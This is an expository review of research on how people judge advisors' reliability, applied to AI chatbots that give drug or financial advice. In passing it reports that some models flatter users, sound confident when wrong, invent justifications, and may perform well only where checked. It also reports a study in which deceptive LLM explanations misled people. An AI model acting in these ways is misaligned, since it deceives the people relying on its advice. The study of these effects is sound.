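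The 50% threshold depends on how unreliable sources behave. If they always assert the claim, as in the example with the careful tone, hearing it can never raise a speaker's credibility. In that example, 70 speakers assert the claim and only 30 of them are reliable, so hearing it reduces r from 60% to 43%. It makes sense to react this way to a salesman who would recommend the product in any case. A chatbot that guesses is more like the coin-flipper.

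This inference depends on how accurate the judge's first opinion is. The woman's 10% was a guess, and the warning was correct, so she would have judged the chatbot less reliable for being right and would give its next warning less weight. Collins and colleagues suggest that the same process helps to polarise political opinion, as each side discounts sources that tell it unwelcome things. An advisor that flatters listeners by repeating whatever they already think will also appear more reliable, although its agreement isn't evidence if it would have agreed with the opposite view too.

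### Goldman's argument about novices and experts

The Bayesian model tells a judge what to do with an estimate of reliability, but not how to arrive at one. Goldman, a philosopher, took up that problem by asking how a layperson could choose between two experts who disagree. He was responding to John Hardwig, who had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Set out in steps, Goldman's argument is roughly this:

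1. A novice has no opinions about the subject that he trusts enough to choose between the experts, and he can't become an expert before he has to decide.
2. The experts contradict each other, so he cannot believe both. Even if people are generally entitled to believe what others tell them, that does not help him choose.
3. What he learns about a speaker can strengthen or destroy his grounds for believing what the speaker says, even if he cannot assess it himself.
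4. He may therefore have good reason to think that one expert has better reasons than the other, without knowing or understanding those reasons.
5. Novices can sometimes obtain evidence of this kind.
6. So a novice can sometimes be justified in trusting one expert more than the other.

To support the third step, Goldman imagines a man sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while a stranger describes the passing traffic. The man has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the stranger is wearing a blindfold. He has learned nothing about the traffic, but he no longer has any reason to believe the descriptions. Hardwig was right that the novice lacks the expert's reasons, but he gave too little weight to the possibility that the novice has other reasons to think the expert's reasons are good.

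Most of the difficulty is in the fifth step. Goldman lists five possible sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, their interests and biases, their track records, the agreement of other experts, and appraisals of the experts by third parties. He wrote about human experts, and some of these sources work quite differently when the advisor is an AI system.

### The five sources of evidence applied to AI advisors

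A novice can occasionally check an expert's arguments directly. Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, which only an expert can assess, from exoteric ones, which a novice can assess too. Most people can't assess whether verapamil slows the breakdown of another drug, but they can check whether a chatbot has contradicted itself. Even when most of a debate is esoteric, a novice may see one expert answer every objection while the other never manages to. Goldman takes this as an inconclusive sign that the first knows more. He is more doubtful about quick, smooth replies, since a well-coached witness can give them.

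Quick, smooth answers are almost no evidence that a language model is right, because it answers just as fluently when it is wrong. Goldman's stronger sign, whether an expert runs out of replies, also loses much of its value, because a chatbot can nearly always produce something in the form of a reply. A judge can still notice when a reply does not address the objection, and debate between AI systems relies on judges doing so.

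The agreement of other experts seems more promising, but only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman gives the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Counting the followers adds nothing, even if the guru is usually right. His proof compares the likelihood ratios. If advisor X accepts a claim, and then advisor Y accepts it too, Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

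P(Y accepts it | X accepts it, and it is true) / P(Y accepts it | X accepts it, and it is false).

If Y is just as likely to go along with X when X is wrong as when X is right, this ratio is 1 and Y's agreement changes nothing. This holds even if Y goes along with X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false. In the earlier example, a second, fully independent speaker who was also 60% likely to be reliable would raise belief from 0.71 to 0.86, while one who only copied the first would leave it at 0.71.

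Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind this argument is not true in general, and that the proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. He still agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea. Whether or not his objection holds for human experts, the ratio above is 1 whenever a second advisor is as likely to agree with an error as with a truth. The practical question is how close AI advisors come to this.

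Language models are more alike than their different brand names suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. This was more common if they came from the same developer or had the same architecture. One closely related pair from Meta gave the same answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so better models will not necessarily provide more independent second opinions.

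Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions to three companies' models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests that overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture may explain this. However, each error was the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome was the same for all three models. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without influencing each other, so the figures overstate how alike the models are.

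*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. The models sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high measured confidence, though the sample was too small for the overlap to be statistically significant. Together, the three studies suggest that a second chatbot's agreement should usually count as evidence, but as much weaker evidence than an independent expert's agreement.

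Disagreement is more useful, because if two chatbots contradict each other about the drugs, at least one is wrong, and the woman has a reason to wait for the pharmacist. She can also look for a source that reached its answer in a different way. Goldman mentions experts who run separate experiments, and others who check a colleague's reasons for flaws the colleague missed. A table of drug interactions compiled by pharmacologists would be a better second source than another chatbot, unless the first chatbot had copied its answer from the table.

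The next source is appraisal by people who assess experts, including the institutions that grant qualifications. Goldman treats a degree as a kind of agreement, because the examiners certify that the candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a score on a published test. The score can show that the system answers many medical questions correctly, but it is weaker evidence of other abilities than a person's score would be, because a doctor who has passed her examinations has also examined patients under supervision. A company may also replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name, and the old score then no longer describes the system in use.

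A novice can often discover an expert's interests and biases more easily than anything else about them. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Part of that gap may have arisen because companies funded work on their more promising drugs, but a reader who knew only the source of the funding would still have had good reason for caution.

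An AI system has no salary, but the company that deploys it has an interest in what it recommends, as with the pharmacy's chatbot. Users can ask who built a system and who pays for it, but it is harder for them to find out what its training rewarded. Goldman warns that a bias shared by a whole field is more serious than one expert's financial interest, because it also affects the colleagues a novice might consult. If most developers train their models on users' approval, a tendency to please users could be such a bias.

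Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence about experts, but it is not obvious how a novice could know whether an expert's past answers were right. His solution is that a statement only experts can assess at one time may be one that anyone can check later. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, someone who cannot repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works after the repair. Repeated success is hard to attribute to luck when many answers were possible.

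AI systems are in some ways easier to test like this than people. A user can put 100 old questions to a chatbot in an evening, and every copy of the same model shares one record. But if the answers were available when the developer trained the model, it may only be repeating them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found a pattern in some of its forecasts consistent with such leakage. A good record on easily checked questions also may not extend to uncheckable ones, especially if training rewarded accuracy only where someone was checking.

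### Whether novices can use the tests

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that Goldman's criteria distinguish reliable experts from unreliable ones, but objects that a novice needs expertise to apply them when it matters. A well-prepared industry spokesman will win a debate against a genuine expert who debates badly. Agreement among experts is good evidence only if it is independent enough, but scientists have to rely on one another constantly, and only someone with detailed knowledge of the field can tell how much of this reliance is healthy. Both sides in a long dispute usually have people with excellent credentials, and each accuses the other of having been bought.

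Track records can be just as hard to interpret. Levy notes that a driver can tell whether her new brakes work but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, someone who follows a chatbot's advice about drugs and feels well the next morning can't tell whether the advice was right or she was lucky. Levy compares novices who apply the criteria with experts who make confident pronouncements outside their field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. If physicists are unreliable judges of epidemiology, he argues, people with no expertise are unlikely to do better.

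The most developed opposing case predates Levy's objection, and he answers it directly. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson (2011) argues that someone with a high-school education and web access can judge scientists' expertise, honesty and responsiveness to criticism. Her main example is climate change. A simple search leads to a survey of scientific papers, of which 75% endorsed or took for granted that humans are warming the climate, 25% took no position on recent climate change, and none rejected the theory.

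Anderson also describes a test that requires no knowledge of the subject. A man who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the man repeats his claim. Anyone can see that he has not answered the evidence. Anderson recognises that the test has limits. If the man had said that two of the fossils could not be ancestors of whales because they were reptiles, he would have been wrong, but his answer would have had the form of a rational response.

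Levy stresses that some opponents can do this. He calls them sophisticated mimics of expertise, who can answer criticism, cite qualified allies and dismiss a consensus as groupthink. Language models are well suited to the same role, since what they do best is write text in the form of a rational response. In the earlier example, the novice has to know how often unreliable advisors pass each test as well as how often reliable ones do. Levy in effect points out that she knows neither rate, and the rate for unreliable advisors may be rising.

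The objection has less force when an advisor fails a test. Anderson's criteria for dishonesty include quoting out of context and repeatedly citing research that does not support one's claims. A novice can sometimes detect these without knowing the field, for example by opening a cited article and seeing that it is about a different drug. She learns much less from finding that one citation is genuine, because an unreliable advisor can easily include a genuine citation. The tests are therefore better for ruling out advisors than for identifying which of the rest deserve trust.

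Levy still thinks people can rely on experts. He thinks the criteria work when someone who already trusts the right people uses the criteria to decide whom else to trust. A person who starts by trusting the wrong people has no easy way to correct the mistake. The woman with the two drugs is better placed, because nobody seriously disputes that pharmacists know about drug interactions. If her pharmacist had previously checked the chatbot's answers about 20 other pairs of common drugs and found them all correct, she would have some reason to believe its answer about a similar pair, but much less reason to believe it about a drug that came onto the market last month.

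## How people weigh the speaker against the argument

Bayes' theorem describes how much weight people should give a speaker's character. Social psychologists test how much weight people actually give it by showing some people a strong argument and others a weak one, and attributing each version to a more credible speaker for some readers and a less credible one for others. Most of this research follows one of two theories from the 1980s, which are more similar than their different terms make them seem.

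### Two theories of persuasion

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, which they set out in full in 1986, is based on how much a listener thinks about the reasons she hears, which they call elaboration. A listener who examines the reasons and compares them with what she already knows takes the central route to an opinion. One who relies on something simpler, such as the speaker's title or the number of arguments, takes the peripheral route. The routes are two ends of a scale, and most people fall between them. A listener's position depends on her motivation, including whether the question affects her, and on her ability, including her knowledge, time and freedom from distraction.

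In this model, a speaker's expertise can affect people in several ways. Someone who is barely thinking may use it as a shortcut, and someone who hasn't decided whether to read on may take it as a reason to do so. Someone who is thinking hard may treat it as evidence, or may read the arguments more favourably because of it. This makes the model realistic but hard to refute, unless researchers predict which effect the expertise will have.

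Shelly Chaiken developed the heuristic-systematic model from 1980 onwards. Systematic processing is much like the central route. Heuristic processing is narrower than the peripheral route because it means applying a learned rule, such as "experts are usually right", while the peripheral route also covers influences that involve no rule, such as a pleasant tune in an advertisement. To apply a rule, the listener has to know it, think of it at the time and believe that it fits the case. Chaiken's model adds that people make an effort only until they are as confident in a judgment as they want to be, so someone already satisfied by a trusted name may never read the argument.

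Both theories predict that the speaker will matter more when listeners are unable or unwilling to assess the reasons. They differ over someone like the woman with the two drugs, who cares a great deal about the answer but can't assess it. In Petty and Cacioppo's model, she takes the peripheral route for lack of ability. In Chaiken's, she should also look harder for rules she can apply, because she wants to be very sure and can't get there by studying the pharmacology. Raising the stakes would then make her rely more on how expert the chatbot seems.

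The theories also differ on how shortcuts combine with careful thought. Petty and Cacioppo expect shortcuts to lose influence as people think more. Chaiken expects people to use both at once, with results that depend on the arguments. A speaker's reputation may add to the arguments' effect, be outweighed by clear arguments on the other side, or influence how people interpret unclear arguments. Petty and Cacioppo's model also allows for this last effect, so finding it does not show which theory is right.

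### Experiments that vary both the speaker and the argument

In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman had 145 students listen to a proposal that undergraduates should pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. Some students heard that the rule might start the following year, when it would affect them, and others that it might start in ten years. The proposal came from either a national commission on higher education or a class at a local high school, and its arguments were either strong or weak. The strength of the arguments largely determined the opinions of students who might have to take the exam, and the source made little difference. The source mattered more than the arguments for students who heard that the rule might start in ten years.

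Despite this result, people who care about a question may still be persuaded by impressive speakers with poor arguments. Karabelnicoff and Madsen, who adopt the same definition of strong and weak arguments in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, explain that the strong arguments in this experiment offered statistics and other data, while the weak ones relied on personal opinion. The students could not check the statistics, so a speaker who made them up would have been just as persuasive, especially to the students who were thinking hardest.

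Attempts to repeat related results have had mixed success. *Many Labs 3* (2016), a replication project that ran the same experiments at many universities, tested whether people who enjoy thinking respond more to the strength of an argument. Strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones, but the gap was not clearly larger among people who enjoy thinking. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) changed the materials and procedure and did find a larger gap among those people. The effect of argument strength therefore seems better supported than the claims about who is most sensitive to it.

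Ability matters more than motivation for claims that people cannot check. Ratneshwar and Chaiken, in *Comprehension's Role in Persuasion* (1991), varied how easily people could understand a message about an unfamiliar product and how expert its source was. The source's expertise influenced attitudes mainly when people had trouble understanding the message.

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) found the same pattern in a setting closer to expert advice. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, mock jurors watched a video of a civil trial in which two scientists disagreed about whether exposure to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, could have caused the plaintiff's illness. The researchers varied how complex one expert's testimony was and how strong his credentials were. Better credentials made him more persuasive only when his testimony was highly complex. When it was simpler, the jurors relied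 mainly on its content.

Credentials are a sign of competence, but jurors also respond to signs of an expert's motives. In *The "Hired Gun" Effect* (2000), Cooper and Neuhaus found that mock jurors neither liked nor believed experts who earned high fees and testified often. This effect also depended on the testimony being hard to follow.

Jurors who can't follow the science have good reason to look at credentials. The results for simpler testimony are more worrying. Plain language helped the jurors understand the claims about PCBs, but it didn't give them a way to check whether those claims were true. They still depended on the expert's word, but had less reason to notice that they did. Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues (2017) found evidence of this in *When Science Becomes Too Easy*. Laypeople agreed more with the claims, and were more confident in their own judgment of them, after reading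 popular science articles than after reading articles written for experts. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain its answer more simply may likewise become more confident in the answer without having any better evidence for it.

People may also think carefully about an argument and still be influenced by who made it. In *Heuristic Processing Can Bias Systematic Processing* (1994), Chaiken and Maheswaran gave students a description of an answering machine and said it came from either *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products independently, or sales material from the discount chain Kmart. The arguments for the machine were strong, weak, or an ambiguous mixture. Some students believed their opinions would affect whether the machine went on sale, while others believed theirs would hardly count.

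Students who thought their opinions hardly counted went by the source, whatever the arguments were. Those who thought their opinions mattered went by the arguments if these were clearly strong or clearly weak. When the description was ambiguous, the source affected this second group's attitudes directly and also changed what they thought as they read, so that the same features prompted more favourable thoughts when the description seemed to come from *Consumer Reports*. Such a reader may sincerely report that the argument convinced her, without realising how much the source had shaped her reading of it. Medical and legal advice often contains similarly ambiguous evidence, such as a small trial or a ruling that only partly fits the case.

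*Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999) objects to the division between speakers and arguments. In the usual experiment, a line or two describes the speaker, while the arguments run to several paragraphs. People who make little effort may use the description of the speaker because it is short and comes first. When Kruglanski and Thompson made the information about the speaker long and demanding, it had more influence on people who were motivated to think. On their account, both kinds of information are evidence, as in the Bayesian model, and people use whichever they have the energy to work through. Thinking carefully about a claim they can't check could then include thinking carefully about its source. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about a drug would probably learn more from spending ten minutes finding out who runs the chatbot and what it sells than from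 rereading its reply.

### What a judge can assess without the facts

A judge can spot some faults in an argument without knowing whether any of its claims are true. The most basic is a conclusion that does not follow from the premises. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so a valid argument for a false conclusion has at least one false premise. Anyone arguing for a wrong answer must therefore either reason badly or include something untrue. A judge without the facts might catch the bad reasoning, but she cannot tell the false premise from a true one. Everyday arguments are rarely strictly valid, so in practice she has to judge how well the reasons would support the conclusion if they were true.

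People are not especially good at this even when it is their only task. *On the Conflict between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) asked people whether conclusions followed logically from pairs of premises. One invalid argument was roughly that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but the premises support a different one, that some cigarettes are not addictive. The table shows how often participants accepted each type of conclusion, averaged over three experiments.

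| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

Participants accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones, so logic affected their answers. But they accepted invalid arguments for believable conclusions more often than valid arguments for unbelievable ones. The woman probably assumes that her doctor would not prescribe a dangerous combination, so she is likely to examine an argument that the tablets are safe less critically than one that they are unsafe.

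*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the question here. Participants judged whether statements such as news headlines were true. An AI system then classified each statement as true or false, sometimes wrongly, and in some conditions explained why. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. They also strengthened belief in false headlines, and weakened belief in true ones, more than a wrong classification with no explanation did.

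The deceptive explanations were less persuasive when they were logically invalid, meaning that the reason given had no real bearing on the classification. Participants' trust in AI and their scores on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect them. Any valid explanation for a wrong classification must have contained something false, so people seem to resist a bad inference more than a false premise. But the invalid explanations may also have been vaguer or more obviously off the subject, so participants could have found them unconvincing without identifying what was wrong. If the pattern is general, an advisor trying to mislead such readers would persuade more of them with an invented fact than with invalid reasoning.

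A judge can also check an argument for consistency. Suppose the chatbot tells the woman that an ingredient of Paxlovid slows the enzyme that clears verapamil from the body, and two paragraphs later that her verapamil level won't change. She can see that the second statement needs explaining without knowing what the enzyme is. She can also ask the question again in a new conversation, or ask a different chatbot. Conflicting answers would expose an error, but a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time.

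A reply is responsive if it addresses the question or objection. If the question is whether verapamil and Paxlovid are safe to take together, a reply that describes each drug separately and concludes that both are safe has not answered it. Evaluators can easily miss this in a long answer because each paragraph may be accurate and on topic. A crude test that requires no pharmacology is to write down the question and look for the sentence that answers it.

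Judges often treat specific claims as a good sign, with some justification. "Ask your doctor about halving the verapamil and check your blood pressure twice a day" commits an advisor to more than "monitor for side effects", and gives a pharmacist something definite to check. But people tend to forget that each added detail is another way to be wrong. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in the following year. According to *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the forecasters who considered the suspension alone gave it an average probability of 0.14%. Others considered a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension, and gave that 0.47%. The longer story cannot be more likely than one of its parts, but it seemed more plausible because it supplied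 a reason for the suspension. Like a careful tone, specific details are easy to imitate, so they are useful mainly to someone who will check them.

### What the label "AI" changes

Many readers of an AI-written argument know only one thing about its source, that it is an AI system. Researchers can isolate the effect of knowing this by showing people the same text under different labels.

Researchers in Germany tested how the named source affects people's judgments of arguments for flu vaccination. They first asked 294 people to rate eight arguments, four written by ChatGPT and four from medical institutions, without naming the sources. On average, participants rated the institutions' arguments as stronger and more correct. The researchers then showed one of the institutions' arguments to 1,029 other people, attributing it to ChatGPT, to Germany's Standing Committee on Vaccination, to the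 committee working with ChatGPT, or to nobody.

On a five-point scale, people rated the argument's strength 0.40 points lower when they thought it came from ChatGPT than when they thought it came from the committee, and 0.22 points lower than when it had no label. These effects were small, with the label accounting for about 2% of the variation in strength ratings and about 5% in correctness ratings. When the argument was credited to both the committee and ChatGPT, people rated its strength 0.25 points lower and its correctness 0.43 points lower than when it was credited to the committee alone, and these ratings were not significantly better than those for ChatGPT alone.

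Most of the participants presumably could not check the medical claims, so it was reasonable for them to consider the source when judging correctness. Changing their view of the argument's strength is harder to justify, since the text was identical. One explanation, suggested by the answering-machine experiment, is that people read the argument less charitably when they thought less of its source. Another is that participants rated strength by whether the text gave a convincing reason, and few people will call a reason convincing if they doubt it is true.

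The gap between the committee label and the ChatGPT label was wider among participants who trusted science or the committee more, but did not depend on how much they trusted AI. The ChatGPT label may therefore have hurt the argument partly because it replaced a respected name. About half the participants had never used a system like ChatGPT, so people who use one every day might react differently.

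*Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels* reports a similar penalty in health, finance and politics. Participants found arguments less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one, even when the AI was presented as an expert. They also found statistics more persuasive than stories, but the type of evidence generally did not change the label's effect. An AI system may therefore be more convincing when it uses statistics than when it tells stories, but still face the same penalty for being an AI.

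Karabelnicoff and Madsen tested the label alongside the speaker's reliability and the argument's strength. They wrote emails in which one employee of a fictional marketing agency gave advice to another. The sender was either helpful and knowledgeable or neither, and supported the advice with either evidence or personal opinion. Half the participants saw emails signed off with "Edited by ChatGPT", although people had written every email. Before and after reading each exchange, participants estimated on a scale from 0 to 100 how likely the recipient was to follow the advice.

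Among the 232 people in the analysis, estimates were about 21 points higher when the sender was reliable than when the sender was unreliable, and about 19 points higher when the argument was strong than when it was weak. They were also about 7 points higher without the ChatGPT label, but participants gave the sender and the argument about as much weight with the label as without it. Strong arguments raised estimates more when they came from a reliable sender, as the Bayesian model predicts, so participants did not treat a reliable sender as a substitute for a strong argument.

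This experiment has two limits as evidence about AI advice. Participants predicted what somebody else would do instead of acting themselves. The label also described ChatGPT as the editor, so a colleague still vouched for the advice. When a chatbot gives advice directly, it is the sender, so a reader's doubts about AI and about the sender are doubts about the same thing. An experiment with a human sender cannot show how readers would combine those doubts.

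Labelling a text as AI-written does not always change how people judge it. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), 1,641 people read human-written news, travel, health or humorous texts, each presented as the work of a person, a person with AI assistance, or an AI. When people thought AI was involved, they were less satisfied and thought the creator less qualified, but they rated the text itself as equally original and trustworthy. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) reported a survey of 606 people, who found short encyclopaedia-style texts similarly credible whether they appeared in a ChatGPT window, on a Wikipedia page or as plain text.

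Readers of these texts had little reason to worry about being wrong, unlike readers of an argument about whether to have an injection. That may explain why the results differed from the German ones, although the experiments also differed in their questions and participants. In all the experiments, the label's effect was much too small to protect readers from a well-written falsehood.

### Preferring human advice and following AI advice

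Investment experiments can measure reliance as well as opinions, because researchers can pay participants based on how well their investments do. In *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (2023), Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes report two such experiments, with 138 and 578 participants. In each round, participants chose how much to invest, received advice from an AI or a human, and then made a final choice. They also rated their preference for the type of advisor on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human).

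Musso and Kappes measured reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final choice − first choice) / (advice − first choice)

In the first experiment, participants gave advice an average weight of 0.43, which means that someone who first invested £100 and was advised to invest £200 would settle on £143. Participants slightly preferred human advisors, with an average rating of about 57, but they moved no further towards human advice than towards AI advice. The second experiment gave the same results. Only people with strong preferences followed their preferred advisor more.

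In a later summary of the two experiments, Musso (2024) concludes that preferring a type of advice and using it are independent. That is too broad, given the exception for strong preferences. A mild preference of 57, on a scale where 50 means indifference, would also be unlikely to affect behaviour much. Even so, asking these participants whom they would rather consult would have been a poor way to predict how far they would follow AI advice.

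*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found a sharper contrast in three experiments with 1,176 people. Participants followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's and were more satisfied with them. But when participants could choose their advisor, most chose the professional. The paper suggests that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. This fits both theories of persuasion, because someone choosing an advisor sees only the label, while someone reading the advice can also consider its content. However, the recommendations may have differed in content as well as source, so the result does not show that people would favour AI if the advice were the same.

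Other research finds a more durable preference for humans. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separates evaluating advice from deciding whether to follow it, and reports a strong advantage for human advice in decisions. In a study of 3,600 Americans, people believed stock-market forecasts most when they came from human analysts, less when they came from humans and AI together, and least when they came from AI alone, according to Scoop's *Do Investors Trust AI For Stock Market Predictions?* Naming ChatGPT rather than leaving the AI model unspecified did not make people believe the forecasts more.

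In the best evidence from real decisions, people also favoured advice with some human involvement. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large European savings bank that sent customers investment advice, some from an AI system alone and some from an AI system with a human banker who had the final say. Customers were more likely to follow the advice when a banker was involved, and its quality was no lower. Yang and colleagues conclude that the banker made the advice more appealing largely by serving as a peripheral cue, apparently not by leading customers to expect better advice from a banker and an AI together.

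The banker made the most difference when the decision was riskier. If risk only made customers think harder about the content, a peripheral cue like the banker should have mattered less. The result is closer to Chaiken's prediction that people who want to be sure but cannot assess the reasons will look harder for something else to rely on. It does not test that prediction directly, because customers facing a large loss may also have wanted a person they could hold responsible.

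People may prefer a human advisor and still be more easily misled by an AI. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (2026), Greubel, Guhling and Herweg asked participants to choose between two imaginary index funds. One fund always cost less overall (University of Bayreuth, 2026), so a patient participant could have calculated the right answer. Some participants decided alone, and others consulted an AI chatbot or a human advisor that recommended either the better fund or the worse one. The chatbot increased the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund, and reduced it by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one. Human advisors with a financial incentive to promote a fund also swayed people, but significantly less.

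In one version, participants learned that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice. The chatbot influenced them just as much as before, even though they had reason to be more cautious. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the label "AI", because the chatbot and the human advisors also wrote different messages. Still, many participants chose the more expensive fund despite being warned about the speaker and being able to work out the sum themselves.

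## Signs of competence: confidence, fluency, length and technical language

People reading a chatbot's advice rarely know how often it has been right, so they have to judge its competence largely by how it writes. They judge other people in much the same way. A pharmacist who knows the answer to a customer's question will usually give it promptly, sound sure of it, use the proper terms and have more to say if asked. One who doesn't know is more likely to hesitate or be vague. The signs of competence tend to go together because they all depend on what the pharmacist knows about the drugs.

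A language model can write confidently, fluently, at length and in technical language without knowing the subject. It learned to write from text in which the manner of an expert appears far more often than most individual facts. There may be thousands of passages in which a pharmacist explains a drug interaction, but only a handful about a particular pair of drugs, so the tone is easier to learn than the facts.

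### Stated confidence

Confidence is a reasonable guide to competence in people, because they are typically more confident when they are more likely to be correct, as Colombatto and Fleming (2026) note in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*. People who sound certain and turn out to be wrong also lose face, which gives them a reason to admit doubt. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reviews research in which people were more likely to ask for advice if the advisor seemed confident.

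A language model's "confidence" can mean either the probability it assigns to an answer or the wording of its reply. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared that probability with what people inferred from the wording. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen option. A small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions and then judged whether each answer was true, and the researchers used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. Participants saw the models' explanations but not these probabilities, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

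The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | The model's own probabilities | Participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

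The models' probabilities contained a fair amount of information about which answers to doubt, but participants received very little of it. Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This finding is weaker than it seems because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 55% right. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would have had good reason to expect better. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

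In a second experiment, the researchers told each model to write that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, whatever probability it had given. For all three models, participants believed the sure-sounding answers most and the unsure-sounding ones least. The models also made up reasons for the level of confidence they were told to express, so a model's stated doubt can be as unfounded as its stated certainty. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

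Each question had appeared with all three wordings, so Steyvers and colleagues could select the cases in which the wording matched the model's own probability. In those cases, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell a reader which of the other three is right, though it might persuade someone like the woman with the two drugs to wait for a pharmacist.

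Matching a model's wording to its probabilities helps only if the probabilities are sound. According to ActuIA, Michael, BenShushan, Bien and Moore (2026) tested GPT-4o, ChatGPT and o3 on tasks of varying difficulty and found that the models' confidence was least reliable on the hard ones. This matters because readers most need a warning on hard questions, though newer models may do better.

People make mistakes when an AI system's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants were more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations when it expressed high confidence, even if the recommendations were wrong. When it expressed low confidence, participants rejected some that were right. They also found the system more useful when it was confident. A developer who relied on users' opinions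 would therefore have a reason to make the system sound more confident, and training on raters' approval may have the same effect.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people wrongly rejected an AI system's confident judgments that someone was lying. Most people are reluctant to believe an accusation, and doubting the accusation may have led them to doubt the system, as in the Bayesian account of implausible claims.

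### Speed and apparent ease

Many AI replies contain no statement of confidence, so readers have to infer it. Colombatto and Fleming studied how people do this in seven experiments. In the first, 113 participants watched another agent choose which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern, and rated from 0 to 100 how confident it seemed. They rated it as more confident when it answered quickly and when it was right. They also gave it higher ratings when the pattern was easier to see, but only if it had answered correctly. These inferences are sensible when the agent is a person, because people's confidence in their own answers varies in much the same way.

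Participants' ratings also depended on whether they believed the agent was a robot or a person. On average, they rated the robot's confidence at 54 and the person's at 46, although the researchers used the same procedure to generate both agents' choices and timings. They also rated the robot as more competent and more trustworthy. The gap in confidence was smaller, at 63 to 59, when the agents compared the populations of two countries, and there was no overall gap when the agents named the emotion on a face.

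Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people see machines as more confident at tasks they expect machines to be good at. They showed participants two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The two algorithms were then equally accurate, at about 65%, but participants still rated the first as more confident, by 59 to 55. A chatbot that has answered a user's easy questions well may likewise seem more confident when she asks a harder one.

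These impressions seem to affect decisions. In another experiment, participants made a choice, saw an advisor's choice and could then switch. Colombatto and Fleming report that when the choices differed, participants switched more often if the advisor was a computer algorithm than if it was another person.

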